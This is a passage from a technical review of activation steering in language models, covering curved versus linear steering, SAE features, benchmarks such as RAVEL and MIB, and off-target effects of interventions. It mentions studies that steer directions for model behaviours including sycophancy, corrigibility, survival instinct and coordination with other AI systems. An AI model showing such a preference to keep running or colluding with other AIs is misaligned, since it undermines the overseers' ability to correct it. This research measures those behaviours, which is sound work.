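Curved steering replaced only the 64 chosen dimensions of the prompt's activation and kept the rest, while straight steering replaced the entire residual stream. This difference, separate from the shape of the path, could have made straight steering look worse than it is. It probably didn't for weekdays, because the activations from the 49 weekday questions can differ from each other in at most 48 dimensions. The 64 chosen dimensions should therefore contain everything that varied between the questions, and the rest of the activation should have been the same under both methods. The same applies to the 48 questions about letters, but not to the 909 about ages.

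In *Riemannian-Manifold Steering*, Oozeer, Raval and colleagues (2026) ran the four tasks on the instruction-tuned version of the model and confined both paths to the same 64 dimensions. The curve's advantage nearly vanished. On their scale of unnaturalness, where lower is better, the curve scored 0.1011 on weekdays and the straight line 0.1014. The curve was slightly better on letters (0.0232 against 0.0261) and slightly worse on months and ages.

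Neither path steered well, so this isn't a clean failure to replicate. The route can't matter much if the intervention hardly changes the answer. Each path made the target day the model's top answer in only 29% of weekday pairs, and for most of each path the top answer wasn't a weekday. Oozeer and colleagues had paraphrased each question in 21 ways, so 64 dimensions probably left out much of what the answer depended on.

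Oozeer and colleagues' own method trains an encoder so that distances between encoded activations match distances between the model's answers, then looks for the shortest path under that measure, replacing all 4,096 dimensions of the activation. Its paths were about twelve times as natural as the alternatives on weekdays and 2.4 times as natural on months, but less natural than both alternatives on letters and ages. They didn't test a straight path through all 4,096 dimensions with the same prompts, so the gains may come from replacing more of the activation rather than from following a curve. A fair test would run straight and curved paths in the full residual stream, on varied phrasings, between endpoints that reliably produce the target answer.

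### When the route matters

The straight and curved paths in these experiments start and end at the same points, so someone who only wants the model to answer "Thursday" can insert the Thursday activation directly and ignore the path. Butt and colleagues make this point to explain why they studied images, where the intermediate states are part of the concept, such as the several kinds of wave and curl between straight and coily hair.

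They generated images at five stages of each concept from the same random starting noise, in a family of image generators called FLUX.1. The activations for the middle stages lay off the line between the extremes. Their method, KANSteer, learns a function e that reads an activation's position along the concept and a function γ that turns positions into points on a curve. It then adds the difference between two points:

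x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x))

The push depends on where the activation starts. If γ is a straight line, the formula reduces to adding a fixed vector. On one version of FLUX.1, a score for how well the change in the image matches the change in the text rose from 0.108 with linear steering to 0.170 with curved steering. FID, which measures how much one collection of images differs from another, fell from 47.9 to 28.6.

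KANSteer also has an advantage for precision that is unrelated to curvature, because it adds a displacement and leaves the rest of the activation in place. The weekday method overwrites all 64 dimensions with an average, which erases the starting day and the increment along with the old answer. This does no harm when the experiment ends with the answer as the next token, but the rest of a longer text might depend on the erased information.

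### Activations the model never produces

Moving activations off the curve is risky because the later layers were not trained on activations there. *Why Steering Works* (2026) attributes the loss of coherence under strong steering mainly to activations leaving the region that supports valid text.

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) is about interventions that may go wrong even though the output looks right, which is harder to notice than incoherent text. The paper shows that three common methods all move activations away from their natural distribution: adding the difference between two averages, replacing activations with SAE reconstructions, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. Some of this divergence is harmless. The change may be in a direction that doesn't affect later layers, or the activation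 may take on an unusual combination of values without crossing any boundary that affects the output.

Their example of harmful divergence is small enough to check by hand. A network takes four numbers and computes three units, each of which becomes zero if negative:

- u₁ = 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- u₂ = h₂ − 0.5
- u₃ = h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

It answers A if any unit is active. The natural A inputs are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates u₁, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates u₂. The natural B inputs, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no units. No natural input activates u₃.

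The average A input minus the average B input is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first B input gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network now answers A, as intended. But u₁ and u₂ are still zero, and the answer comes entirely from u₃ = 0.5. A researcher would wrongly conclude that the vector works through the network's normal mechanism for A.

The active u₃ can also have effects that appear only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, C, with the score u₃ + v − 1, where v comes from the context. After the intervention, A and B both score 0.25, and the network breaks the tie in favour of A. It switches to C once v exceeds 0.75, whereas without the intervention v would have to exceed 1.25. The intervention would therefore look safe in a test that used only low values of v. Grant and colleagues call this a dormant behavioural change, and note that ruling it out would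 require testing every possible context.

Their remedy applies to trained interventions, such as learned subspace swaps. It penalizes the distance between the altered activation and the average of natural activations with the intended properties. In a Llama-based model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering accuracy. On artificial data, the penalty cut one measure of divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and the learned subspaces transferred better to new classes. But the penalty discourages harmless divergence as much as harmful divergence, and Grant and colleagues have no reliable way to tell the two apart.

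Keeping altered activations near natural ones also requires a careful definition of "near". Grant and colleagues suggest projecting an altered activation onto the region spanned by natural examples of the target class. This works when the target class is a single weekday. If the examples covered all seven days, the region would include the inside of the circle formed by the days, and the midpoint between Monday and Thursday would count as natural.

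### One curve, many SAE features

No single SAE feature can represent a whole curve, so an SAE has to use several. It can use a few features together as coordinates for the whole curve, which *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* calls capture, or it can shatter the curve into short stretches with a separate feature for each. SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B mostly did something in between, called dilution, in which many features cover overlapping stretches. For the years of history, the same paper found features for the last digit, which activate every ten years, and others for the decade. For temperature, Goodfire found a feature for cold weather at one end of the curve and one for extreme heat at the other.

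Amplifying one such feature moves an activation in a straight line rather than along the curve. Suppose a feature's decoder direction points from the centre of the circle to Wednesday. Adding it with strength 2 to a Monday activation gives a point at radius 2.03, about twice as far from the centre as any real day, and its angle is still closest to Tuesday's. A stronger push would move the point closer to Wednesday's angle but further from the circle.

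The labels of SAE features may not show that the features belong together. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve of words that rhyme to varying degrees with "-ore". The 23 features that reconstruct it have labels such as words beginning with "Port", parties in legal opinions, and human evolution.

Features for neighbouring stretches of a curve needn't have similar decoder directions, and cosine similarity failed to group the features for colours, days and temperature by family. Statistics on which features tend to be active together or separately worked better. The comparison used only three features per family, but it suggests that NIFS and neighbour density, which both find a feature's neighbours by cosine similarity, could miss features that cover the rest of the same concept.

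### Which concepts have a known shape?

People knew the order of weekdays, months, letters, ages, years, temperatures and colours before anyone examined a network, and fitting the spline requires that knowledge. Researchers must label examples with their values and, for letters and ages, also supply the order. For weekdays and months the order came from the activations, but the researchers still had to specify that the curve closes. Oozeer and colleagues avoid labelling each prompt but still need a short list of possible answers, such as the seven day names.

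Nobody has such a list for deception or refusal. Even emotions, which can be arranged from unpleasant to pleasant, have no agreed sequence like the calendar's. *Curveball Steering* (2026) finds curvature in activations connected with behaviours such as corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction. In many regions, the shortest path that follows the learned geometry is much longer than the straight line. This is a reason to doubt fixed vectors for these behaviours, but it doesn't show which position on the surface corresponds to which behaviour. Wurgaft and colleagues leave refusal, sycophancy and persuasion to future work, and add that such concepts may require several geometric structures or something other than geometry.

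They also didn't test effects on concepts outside the family. Every weekday prompt asks about weekdays, and all tokens other than day names go into a single "other" category. If steering from Monday to Thursday made the model more likely to name a month, the measurement would show only a rise in "other". A change in the tone of a later paragraph wouldn't show up at all. A better test would steer the day in a sentence such as "The meeting is on Monday 3 March in Paris", then ask the model about the month and the city.

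## Does steering one concept leave its neighbours alone?

Testing whether steering one concept affects its neighbours requires measuring other concepts too, and many steering studies don't do this. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives an example. Adding a harmful intent to questions cut a model's accuracy to 48.1%, and steering against one refusal feature brought it back to 93%, but the researchers reported no broad check of what else had changed. Researchers who do measure other concepts usually find that several of them change too, and that the distance between directions poorly predicts how much they change.

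### Four concepts in artificial sentences

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) built a test with known labels by writing a grammar that generates English sentences and labels each one for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other). For example, "The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings" is labelled active, present, positive and science. The grammar produced 382,459 sentences for training and 1,007 for testing.

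They trained several types of SAE on the activations of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and first checked how cleanly the features separate the four concepts. A feature may help to predict more than one concept. If pⱼ is the share of its importance that goes to concept j, its disentanglement score is

D = 1 + Σⱼ pⱼ log pⱼ

where the base of the logarithm is the number of concepts. A feature that is useful for only one concept scores 1, and a feature that is equally useful for all of them scores 0. With four concepts, a feature that is 90% about tense and 10% about sentiment scores 0.77.

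Every type of SAE scored highly. The main flaw was that each concept was spread over many features, so a probe usually needed about ten of them before its accuracy levelled off. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering to be selective. They thought that any failure would come from moving the target concept too little.

To test this, they took each value of each concept, such as past tense, and found the feature whose activity correlated with it best. They set that feature to five times its highest activation in the training data, and used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every value changed. If Δⱼ(i) is the change in value j when they steer the feature for value i, then

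selectivity(i) = |Δᵢ(i)| / Σⱼ |Δⱼ(i)|

The sum covers only the values of the other three concepts, so steering towards science isn't penalised for making news less likely. A selectivity of 1 means the intended effect is as large as all the off-target effects together, and selectivity has no upper limit.

The table gives the mean selectivity over all values, with the best single value in brackets. Top-K SAEs keep only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, and shift SAEs are trained on the differences between pairs of activations. The second column shows how strongly science and positive sentiment went together in the sentences used to train the SAE.

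| SAE | Correlation in training sentences | Selectivity, Pythia-70M | Selectivity, Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| Shift | 0.1 | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| Shift | 0.9 | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.36 (0.83) |

At a selectivity of 0.25, the off-target effects add up to four times the intended effect. There are between seven and nine of them, so a typical one would be about half the size of the intended effect. At a selectivity of 0.84, it would be about 15% of the size.

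A shift from present to past counts twice in the sum, once for each tense, which makes the absolute scores look somewhat worse than if each concept counted once. Measuring more concepts would also lower every score, so these scores aren't comparable with those from a study of fifty concepts.

Voice, tense, sentiment and domain have little to do with each other, so this is evidence of spill between unrelated concepts rather than neighbours. Spill didn't consistently get worse when two concepts appeared together more often. When the correlation between science and positive sentiment rose from 0.1 to 0.9, mean selectivity went up in four of the six comparisons and down in two. But only the SAE was trained on the correlated sentences. The language models were frozen, so the experiment can't show whether concepts that a model itself learned together are harder to separate.

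All the selectivity scores come from steering at five times a feature's highest activation. This is well outside the feature's normal range, so some of the off-target change may be general damage rather than a link between particular concepts. The choice of features doesn't seem to be the whole problem. When Mueller and colleagues selected features by their estimated effect on the probes instead of by correlation, the changes were larger but selectivity was slightly lower.

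A probe measures the model's activations, which may change without a visible change in the text. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, compared activations and text for mathematical concepts in two reasoning models. Gangloff ran text written by the steered model through the unsteered model and measured how far the unsteered model's activations extended along the concept's vector. Steering raised this measure by 0.21 standard deviations, but a language model acting as judge detected no difference in the text. The judge did detect a difference when a single sentence about a concept was inserted into ordinary text, which raised the measure by only 0.15.

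If probes can detect changes that no reader would notice, some of the off-target effects that Mueller and colleagues measured may be harmless. But readers might not notice some of the intended effects either, so it's unclear whether selectivity would be better or worse if measured in the text.

### Effects that add up can still spill

Mueller and colleagues also steered two features at once. They predicted the result by adding the changes each feature had caused separately. The R² between predicted and actual results was 0.98 to 1.00 for every SAE in their table. They call such features disjoint, meaning that neither changes the effect of the other.

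It may seem odd that two features can leave each other's effects alone and still each move several concepts. A small example with invented numbers shows that there is no conflict:

| Steered feature | Change in science | Change in positive sentiment |
|---|---|---|
| Science | 4 | 2 |
| Positive sentiment | 1 | 3 |
| Both | 5 | 5 |

The last row is the sum of the other two, so the features are disjoint. Yet steering towards science also makes the text more positive, and vice versa.

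Additivity is what one would expect if the later layers respond to steering in a roughly linear way. Suppose that gₖ describes how sensitive concept k is to a push in each direction. Adding a vector v then changes the concept by gₖ·v, and adding v and w together changes it by

gₖ·(v + w) = gₖ·v + gₖ·w

This holds for any two vectors, even two that point in almost the same direction. Selectivity is much more demanding, because gₖ·v must be close to zero for every concept except the target.

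The near-perfect R² is therefore weaker evidence of separation than it looks. Mueller and colleagues interpret it as showing that the features operate over separate subspaces, but two features with a cosine of 0.9 would pass the same test in a linear system. Their practical conclusion doesn't depend on that interpretation. To show that two mechanisms are independent, a researcher has to change one and check whether the behaviour associated with the other changes.

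If additivity makes side effects predictable, one could try to cancel them. In the example, steering science at 1.2 times the original strength and positive sentiment at −0.8 times would raise science by 4.8 − 0.8 = 4 and leave sentiment unchanged (2.4 − 2.4 = 0). Mueller and colleagues tested only positive strengths, so it's an open question whether this works in practice. It would also cancel only the side effects that someone had measured.

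### Does a low cosine mean few side effects?

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, tested the link between closeness and side effects directly. The experiment used four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5. It covered seven behaviours:

- sycophancy
- refusal
- hallucination
- corrigibility
- survival instinct, a preference for continuing to run
- myopic reward, a preference for immediate rewards
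- coordination with other AI systems

Raj computed each behaviour's direction from pairs of opposite answers to the same question. Test questions also had two possible answers, and Raj scored a behaviour by the average probability B that the model gave to the answer showing it. The transfer from behaviour i to behaviour j is the change in that score when one steers with i's direction:

T(i→j) = Bⱼ(steering i) − Bⱼ(no steering)

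Seven behaviours give 42 ordered pairs, and measuring each pair at seven depths in each of four models makes 1,176 measurements. The added vector was always 20% as long as a typical activation at the same layer, so Raj could compare depths fairly.

Steering along one direction tended to strengthen another direction's behaviour if the cosine between them was positive, and to weaken it if the cosine was negative. The rank correlation between cosine and transfer averaged 0.290 over the 28 combinations of model and depth, and ranged from 0.214 to 0.372 across the four models. This is very unlikely to be chance, because Raj swapped the names of the behaviours in all 5,040 possible ways and, judging by the reported p-value, the correct names gave the strongest correlation.

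Raj then ignored the signs and found a correlation of 0.042 between the size of the cosine and the size of the transfer. About 60% of the shuffles gave a correlation at least as strong (p = 0.598). So the cosine is somewhat useful for predicting which way another behaviour will move, but almost useless for predicting how far.

Four invented pairs show how both results can be true at once:

| Pair | Cosine | Transfer |
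|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| C | −0.1 | −0.04 |
| D | −0.5 | −0.01 |

The signs always agree, and the rank correlation with signs is 0.6. But the pairs with the larger cosines have the smaller effects.

A developer who wants to reduce sycophancy might have two candidate directions, one with cosines close to zero with the directions for six other behaviours, and one with several cosines around 0.4. Raj's measurements give no support for assuming that the first is safer because it looks isolated. To compare them, the developer would have to steer with each direction and measure the six other behaviours. This takes more work than computing cosines, but still only a few runs of the model, and it would cover only the behaviours on the list.

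The size of the cosine may still matter. Three of the seven behaviours had fewer than 100 test questions and most transfers were small, so noise could hide a weak relation. A probability already near 1 also has little room to rise. And the average gives every depth the same weight, including those where steering hardly affected other behaviours. But the result agrees with that of Ong and colleagues, who also found that the plain cosine was a poor predictor of side effects.

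Depth made a clearer difference. The average size of the transfer was about 0.036 at a point 42% of the way through the model, and between 0.006 and 0.016 at the six other depths. Steering also tends to work best around that point. When Raj separately looked for the most steerable layer for each behaviour in each model, 15 of the 28 chosen layers were at that depth. A developer who picks a layer because the target responds strongly there may also be picking the layer with the most transfer.

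Raj compared the directions with random vectors, scaled to disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the directions did. The random vectors barely moved the target behaviour, so the directions were specific in one sense. But a direction can pass this test and still affect other behaviours, because the test measures only whether it moves the target more than a random vector does.

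Raj also tested whether steering damaged general abilities. For each behaviour, Raj chose a steering strength meant to lower scores by no more than 3 percentage points on any of three standard benchmarks, then tried the same interventions on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems not used to choose the strength. The limit did not reliably hold on GSM8K, where accuracy fell by about 10 points on average, although the drop was clearly distinguishable from noise in only 14 of 56 cases.

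Some of the spill may come from the way researchers usually steer. *The Information Geometry of Softmax* compares an ordinary straight push with "dual steering", which moves in a different set of coordinates derived from the model's output probabilities. Both made the target concept more likely, but as its probability approached 1, the ordinary push increasingly distorted the probabilities that should have stayed the same, while dual steering largely preserved them. The result is encouraging, but it concerns next-word probabilities, not behaviours like sycophancy.

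### Moving a city to another country

RAVEL, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, tests neighbouring concepts more directly, because it covers a city's country, continent, language and time zone, which are all related. Its overall score averages two measures. Cause is how often swapping in part of another city's activation changes the target attribute, and Iso is how often the other attributes stay the same.

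*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for SAEs, includes a version of RAVEL. In this test, the SAE encodes the tokens "Paris" and "Tokyo", and a trained mask selects which features to copy from "Tokyo" to "Paris".

An intervention that does nothing would score 0% on Cause and 100% on Iso, for an overall score of 50%. In the original experiments on Llama 2 7B, SAE features scored 48.6% overall on held-out cities and other entities, and 46.8% on new phrasings. Replacing the whole activation scored about 40%. The SAE had only 16,384 features, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

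Methods that learn from examples of successful swaps did better. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which looks for a subspace (a small set of directions) that changes the target attribute when swapped, scored 56.5% and 57.3%. Huang and colleagues' version, MDAS, also trains the subspace to leave other attributes unchanged, which raised the scores to 60.1% and 65.6%. Training can therefore prevent some of the unwanted changes to other attributes, but only if one knows in advance which attributes to protect.

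*MIB* (2025), a broader benchmark, repeated the test for cities on Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. Half of its questions are about an attribute that should stay the same, so a method that changes nothing again scores about 50%. The table gives each method's score at its best layer, first for Gemma and then for Llama. For neurons and SAE features, a trained mask determined which ones to swap.

| Attribute to change | DAS | Neurons | SAE features | Whole activation |
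|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 85, 83 | 71, 80 | 72, 72 | 62, 62 |
| Country | 67, 64 | 65, 59 | 56, 57 | 57, 53 |
| Language | 70, 70 | 58, 64 | 59, 57 | 56, 57 |

SAE features were no better overall than plain neurons. For country, they scored only slightly higher than no intervention would. This may be partly due to the scoring, which penalises a change of continent even when the change of country requires it.

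Newer SAEs score higher in the SAEBench version, though scores from that version aren't comparable with those in the table. In *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026), five SAEs that differed only in their random seed averaged 0.717 overall on Gemma-2-2B, with a Cause score of 0.698 and an Iso score of 0.736. Roughly three in ten attempts to change the target failed, and about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same changed.

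Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the test five times on a single SAE. The overall score was stable at 0.706, with a standard deviation of 0.001, but the Cause score varied much more, with a standard deviation of 0.019. Since the overall score is the average of Cause and Iso, Iso must have moved by about the same amount in the opposite direction. The balance between changing the target and sparing everything else apparently differed slightly from run to run. A single run is therefore enough to compare the overall scores of two SAEs, but not to show that one changes its target more reliably.

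Reducing feature splitting doesn't seem to help much with isolating concepts. *C²R* (2026) describes a training method that makes SAEs split concepts less often, and the resulting SAEs did about as well on RAVEL as ordinary ones. The paper presents this as evidence that the method does no harm, but if splitting were the main reason for poor isolation, the score would probably have risen.

The method proposed in *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) scored lower than DAS in all six comparisons on RAVEL, although it beat the other published methods in all but one.

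With ordinary DAS, swapping the subspace for a city's continent also changed its time zone in 62% of cases. MDAS removed most effects of this kind, but country was still hard to separate from language, and latitude from longitude. All five methods that learned from labels had trouble with these same pairs, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the model rather than from any one method.

Knowing how two concepts are related in the world is not enough to predict whether a method can change one without the other. Country and language are closely related, so we would expect them to be entangled if relatedness causes entanglement. Latitude and longitude don't fit this explanation. Huang and colleagues describe them as the least correlated of the pairs they discuss, though the answers for both are numbers of the same kind. Language and continent don't fit it either, because they are clearly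 related but could be separated.

The layer matters too. For the country subspace that MDAS found in Llama 2, Iso rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so an attempt to separate two attributes might fail at one layer and succeed a few layers later.

### Biases that nobody targeted

The best-known early evidence of off-target effects in a large commercial model comes from Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). A few months earlier, the company's researchers had made Claude 3 Sonnet talk about the Golden Gate Bridge by amplifying one SAE feature. In the new study, they steered 29 features related to social bias and politics and measured how each one affected the model's answers on a set of tests, including BBQ, a benchmark that scores nine kinds of social bias, and multiple-choice questions about abortion and immigration.

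They first looked for steering strengths that left the model usable. Between −5 and 5 on their scale, steering any of the 29 features had relatively little effect on accuracy in two knowledge tests. Outside this range, accuracy dropped sharply.

Steering had off-target effects well within the safe range. One feature is active in discussions of gender bias. Raising its strength from −5 to 5 increased the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by even more, 13%, although the feature isn't necessarily active in texts about age. The feature's label was a poor guide even to its effect on gender bias, since amplifying awareness of gender bias made the model more biased on gender by this measure.

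On the political questions, a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points. It also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, while the feature that was supposed to be about immigration raised that share by only 3.9.

The comparison is less damning than it sounds. According to the feature list in the *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus and colleagues, 2024), the immigration feature responds to the idea of foreigners taking jobs from native workers, which is one argument about immigration that a text can mention in order to reject. The abortion feature represents a political position, so steering it may simply be a more effective way to shift political opinions in general.

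Spillover between related biases is desirable when the aim is to reduce social bias as a whole. Steering a feature for presenting multiple perspectives lowered bias scores in all nine BBQ categories without reducing accuracy on the benchmark. At strength 5, it reduced age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%. Steering a feature for neutrality also lowered all nine scores, but slightly reduced accuracy.

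These early results have limits. Anthropic tested 29 features out of millions and estimated each probability from ten sampled answers, which makes small differences unreliable. The researchers also steered the model while it was reading the question, not just while it was answering, so some effects may come from a distorted reading.

*The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, a later paper on social bias, found a different kind of failure when it compared pretrained models with fine-tuned ones. Steering suppressed stereotyped outputs in the pretrained models, as intended, but in the fine-tuned models it mostly suppressed outputs unrelated to stereotypes. An aggregate score did not show this difference, so a bias score can improve even when the intervention mostly affects unrelated outputs.

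*SteeringSafety* (2025) uses the word "entanglement" to describe how intervening on one safety behaviour can affect others, and notes that ordinary training can have such side effects too. For example, training on human feedback can make a model more sycophantic.

Even a plain instruction can have the same effect. Durmus and colleagues told Claude to adopt various views on abortion and then asked it about immigration. It chose anti-immigration answers 16.3% of the time when told to support abortion rights in general, and 51.5% of the time when told to oppose abortion in general. Instructions about immigration also shifted the share of anti-abortion answers, from 29.6% to about 52%.

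The instructions mentioned only one issue, so the model must have inferred the other opinion or picked it up by association. The two opinions tend to go together among people in the United States. If the abortion feature represents a type of speaker, then a shift on immigration is part of representing that speaker accurately. But the shift is an error if a developer meant to change only one opinion, and a multiple-choice score can't distinguish the two cases.

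## Why can a concept be easy to find but hard to change on its own?

Mueller and colleagues could tell tense, voice, sentiment and domain apart with SAE features, but steering those features changed several of the concepts at once. A concept can be easier to find than to change for at least four reasons, and more than one can apply at once. The vector that best detects a concept may not be the one that produces it. A feature's effect can depend on the context. Later layers respond strongly to only a few directions. A concept also affects the positions of many related concepts, so removing one direction doesn't remove all trace of it.

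### Detecting a concept and producing it

One SAE feature in Gemma-2-2B activates on the word "primary". When Arad and colleagues amplified it at low and medium strengths, it had no clear effect. At high strength, the model repeated the word "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". Amplifying a feature in a later layer made the model write fluently about a girl's messy hair, even though words for hair weren't what activated that feature. Arad and colleagues call the first an input feature and the second an output feature.

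To tell them apart, they passed each feature's decoder direction straight to the model's output layer and listed the 20 tokens it would promote most. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. For the output score, they amplified the feature while the model read "In my experience," and took the highest-ranked token from the list. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of |V| tokens, the output score is the increase that steering causes in

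(1 − r/|V|) p

The "primary" feature has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The hair feature scores 0 and 0.81.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features in every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and in the layers between, both scores were low. Few features scored highly on both, and steering with those could go wrong as it did with "primary". For example, a feature for "contact" made the model write about lenses.

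Keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average number of listed tokens in the steered texts from 0.5–0.6 to 1.1–1.4. Discarding the same number of features at random made no significant difference. This test is partly circular, because the output score and the measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench is a fairer test, since a language model judges the answers. Selecting features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the AxBench score on Gemma-2-9B from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31, gains of 86% and 21%. Arad and colleagues report a larger, two- to threefold improvement because they compare their results with the lower scores that AxBench had published for SAEs. The filtered averages also appear to leave out concepts whose features failed the threshold, so they don't measure how well steering works for those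 concepts.

The same difference appears in directions that researchers compute from labelled examples. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ Δ

Here Δ is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it, and Σ describes how much activations vary within each group. When λ is large, w is the mean difference Δ. As λ shrinks, w puts less weight on coordinates that vary a lot for unrelated reasons, which usually makes it a better detector.

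Suppose a concept raises two coordinates of the activation, by 2 and 1 on average. Other things in the text make these coordinates vary independently, with standard deviations of 2 and 0.5. The mean difference is (2, 1), but the best detector divides each difference by that coordinate's variance, which gives (2/4, 1/0.25), or (0.5, 4). The first coordinate gets little weight because it is so noisy. Activations with and without the concept are 2.2 standard deviations apart along the detector and only 1.2 along the mean difference. But the cosine between these two vectors is only 0.55, and steering with the detector would mostly change the second coordinate, while the concept mostly changes the first.

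Sadeghi and Becker tested truthfulness and sentiment in three chat models from different companies. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all changed the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, since otherwise a direction might appear better just because it disturbed the model more. In all six combinations of model and concept, the best steering direction was closer to the mean difference than the best probe was. When they repeated the comparison at ten depths, this held in 59 of the 60 combinations of model, concept and depth.

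When steering sentiment, a direction between the two extremes had a 27% to 56% stronger effect than the mean difference. But this advantage shrank or disappeared when the texts used for probing and steering matched, so it doesn't give a general rule for choosing a direction.

A feature can also fail to detect a concept but still produce it. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) demonstrated this in a small artificial network whose true concept directions were known. Some pairs of concepts had exactly opposite directions. A single SAE feature could match both by absolute cosine similarity, but it activated for only one. Ablating the feature had no effect when the other concept was present, but steering with it in the appropriate direction selectively changed that other concept.

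In Bal's experiments, a well-trained SAE appeared to recover 22 concepts, but the features matched to 2 of them never activated for those concepts. In a poorly trained SAE, this happened for 17 of 22, even though every match had a cosine similarity of at least 0.9. The network was built to make this problem visible, so these rates are weak evidence of how common it is in language models. But they show that even a nearly perfect match between directions doesn't establish what a feature responds to.

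### One feature, many effects

Even a feature that strongly affects the output may not do the same thing everywhere. Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removed the same feature in up to 64 contexts and compared the results, a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis (FEGA). In each context they ran the model from the SAE's reconstruction of the activation, once with the feature and once without it. They then measured the change in the logits, which are the scores that the model turns into probabilities for the next token:

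Δ = logits without the feature − logits with the feature

At the intervention layer, removing a feature always subtracts a multiple of the same decoder direction. Later layers may then transform this change differently in each context before it reaches the output.

The changes from all contexts form a cloud of vectors. FEGA rescales each vector to length 1 and computes the average cosine between pairs. If this average is high enough, the feature has one consistent effect. Otherwise, FEGA checks for other patterns, such as effects along one line but with opposite signs, several distinct groups, or a spread confined to a few dimensions.

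Hoang and colleagues expected the pattern to depend on what the feature does, and borrowed two terms from programming to describe the difference. A value-like feature carries a fixed piece of information, such as the country a city is in. A pointer-like feature helps perform an operation on whatever is in the prompt, such as copying a word that appeared earlier. Removing a copying feature should make "apple" less likely in one prompt and "car" less likely in another, so the feature can have a clear function without a consistent effect on the logits.

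They looked for value-like features with the RAVEL test for cities and countries. For pointer-like features, they used tasks in which the model had to copy from a sequence of random words, look up labels defined in the prompt, apply rules about invented categories, or translate words in a given format. Translation is a mixed case, since it also requires knowing the vocabulary. All the features came from three SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma-2-2B. One, the Matryoshka SAE, nests smaller dictionaries inside larger ones.

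| Features | Number analysed | One consistent effect | Effects mostly within a few dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value-like, ReLU SAE | 7,715 | 5 (0.06%) | 14.0% |
| Value-like, Top-K SAE | 1,167 | 14 (1.2%) | 36.3% |
| Value-like, Matryoshka SAE | 1,750 | 6 (0.3%) | 30.3% |
| Pointer-like, all three SAEs | 239 | 3 (1.3%) | 1.3% |

Features with a single consistent effect are very rare in both groups. The groups differ as expected only in the last column, where value-like features much more often have effects that stay within a few dimensions. For instance, removing a feature for France might favour other countries in one sentence and other languages in another.

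The percentages depend on thresholds that Hoang and colleagues chose, and more than half of the value-like features didn't fit any of their categories. FEGA also compares changes across the entire vocabulary, so two interventions that both make "France" less likely could still count as different because they affect thousands of other tokens differently. A developer might call those interventions consistent unless they also cared about off-target effects.

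The strength of steering can change a feature's effect too. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Gemma-2-2B whose strongest examples suggested it represents disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to questions about its interests contained such a disclaimer. Steering against the feature lowered this to 61.1%, as expected from the label. But it also raised the share of answers in which the model called itself "we" from 5.6% to 100%. The text remained about as varied as normal, so this wasn't a sign of general breakdown.

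Steering a similar feature in Qwen3-1.7B reduced disclaimers in both directions, from 87.5% without steering to 3.1% with strong negative steering and zero with strong positive steering. At moderate positive strength, the model took on the voice of a contemplative philosopher, but only 12 of 96 answers were free of heavy repetition. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen screened all 50 of their top-ranked Qwen features and found no other clean switch of this kind. Their Gemma result therefore shows that a label can miss part of a feature's effect, but not that this is common.

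### Directions that later layers ignore

A probe can use any dimension of an activation, but the later layers are much more selective. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, worked out how a small push affects the probability of tokens that express a concept. Let p be the model's probabilities for the next token, and let r be 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. If the matrix J describes how the logits respond to small changes in the activation, then adding a small vector v changes the concept's total probability by about

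Cov(r, Jv) = σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

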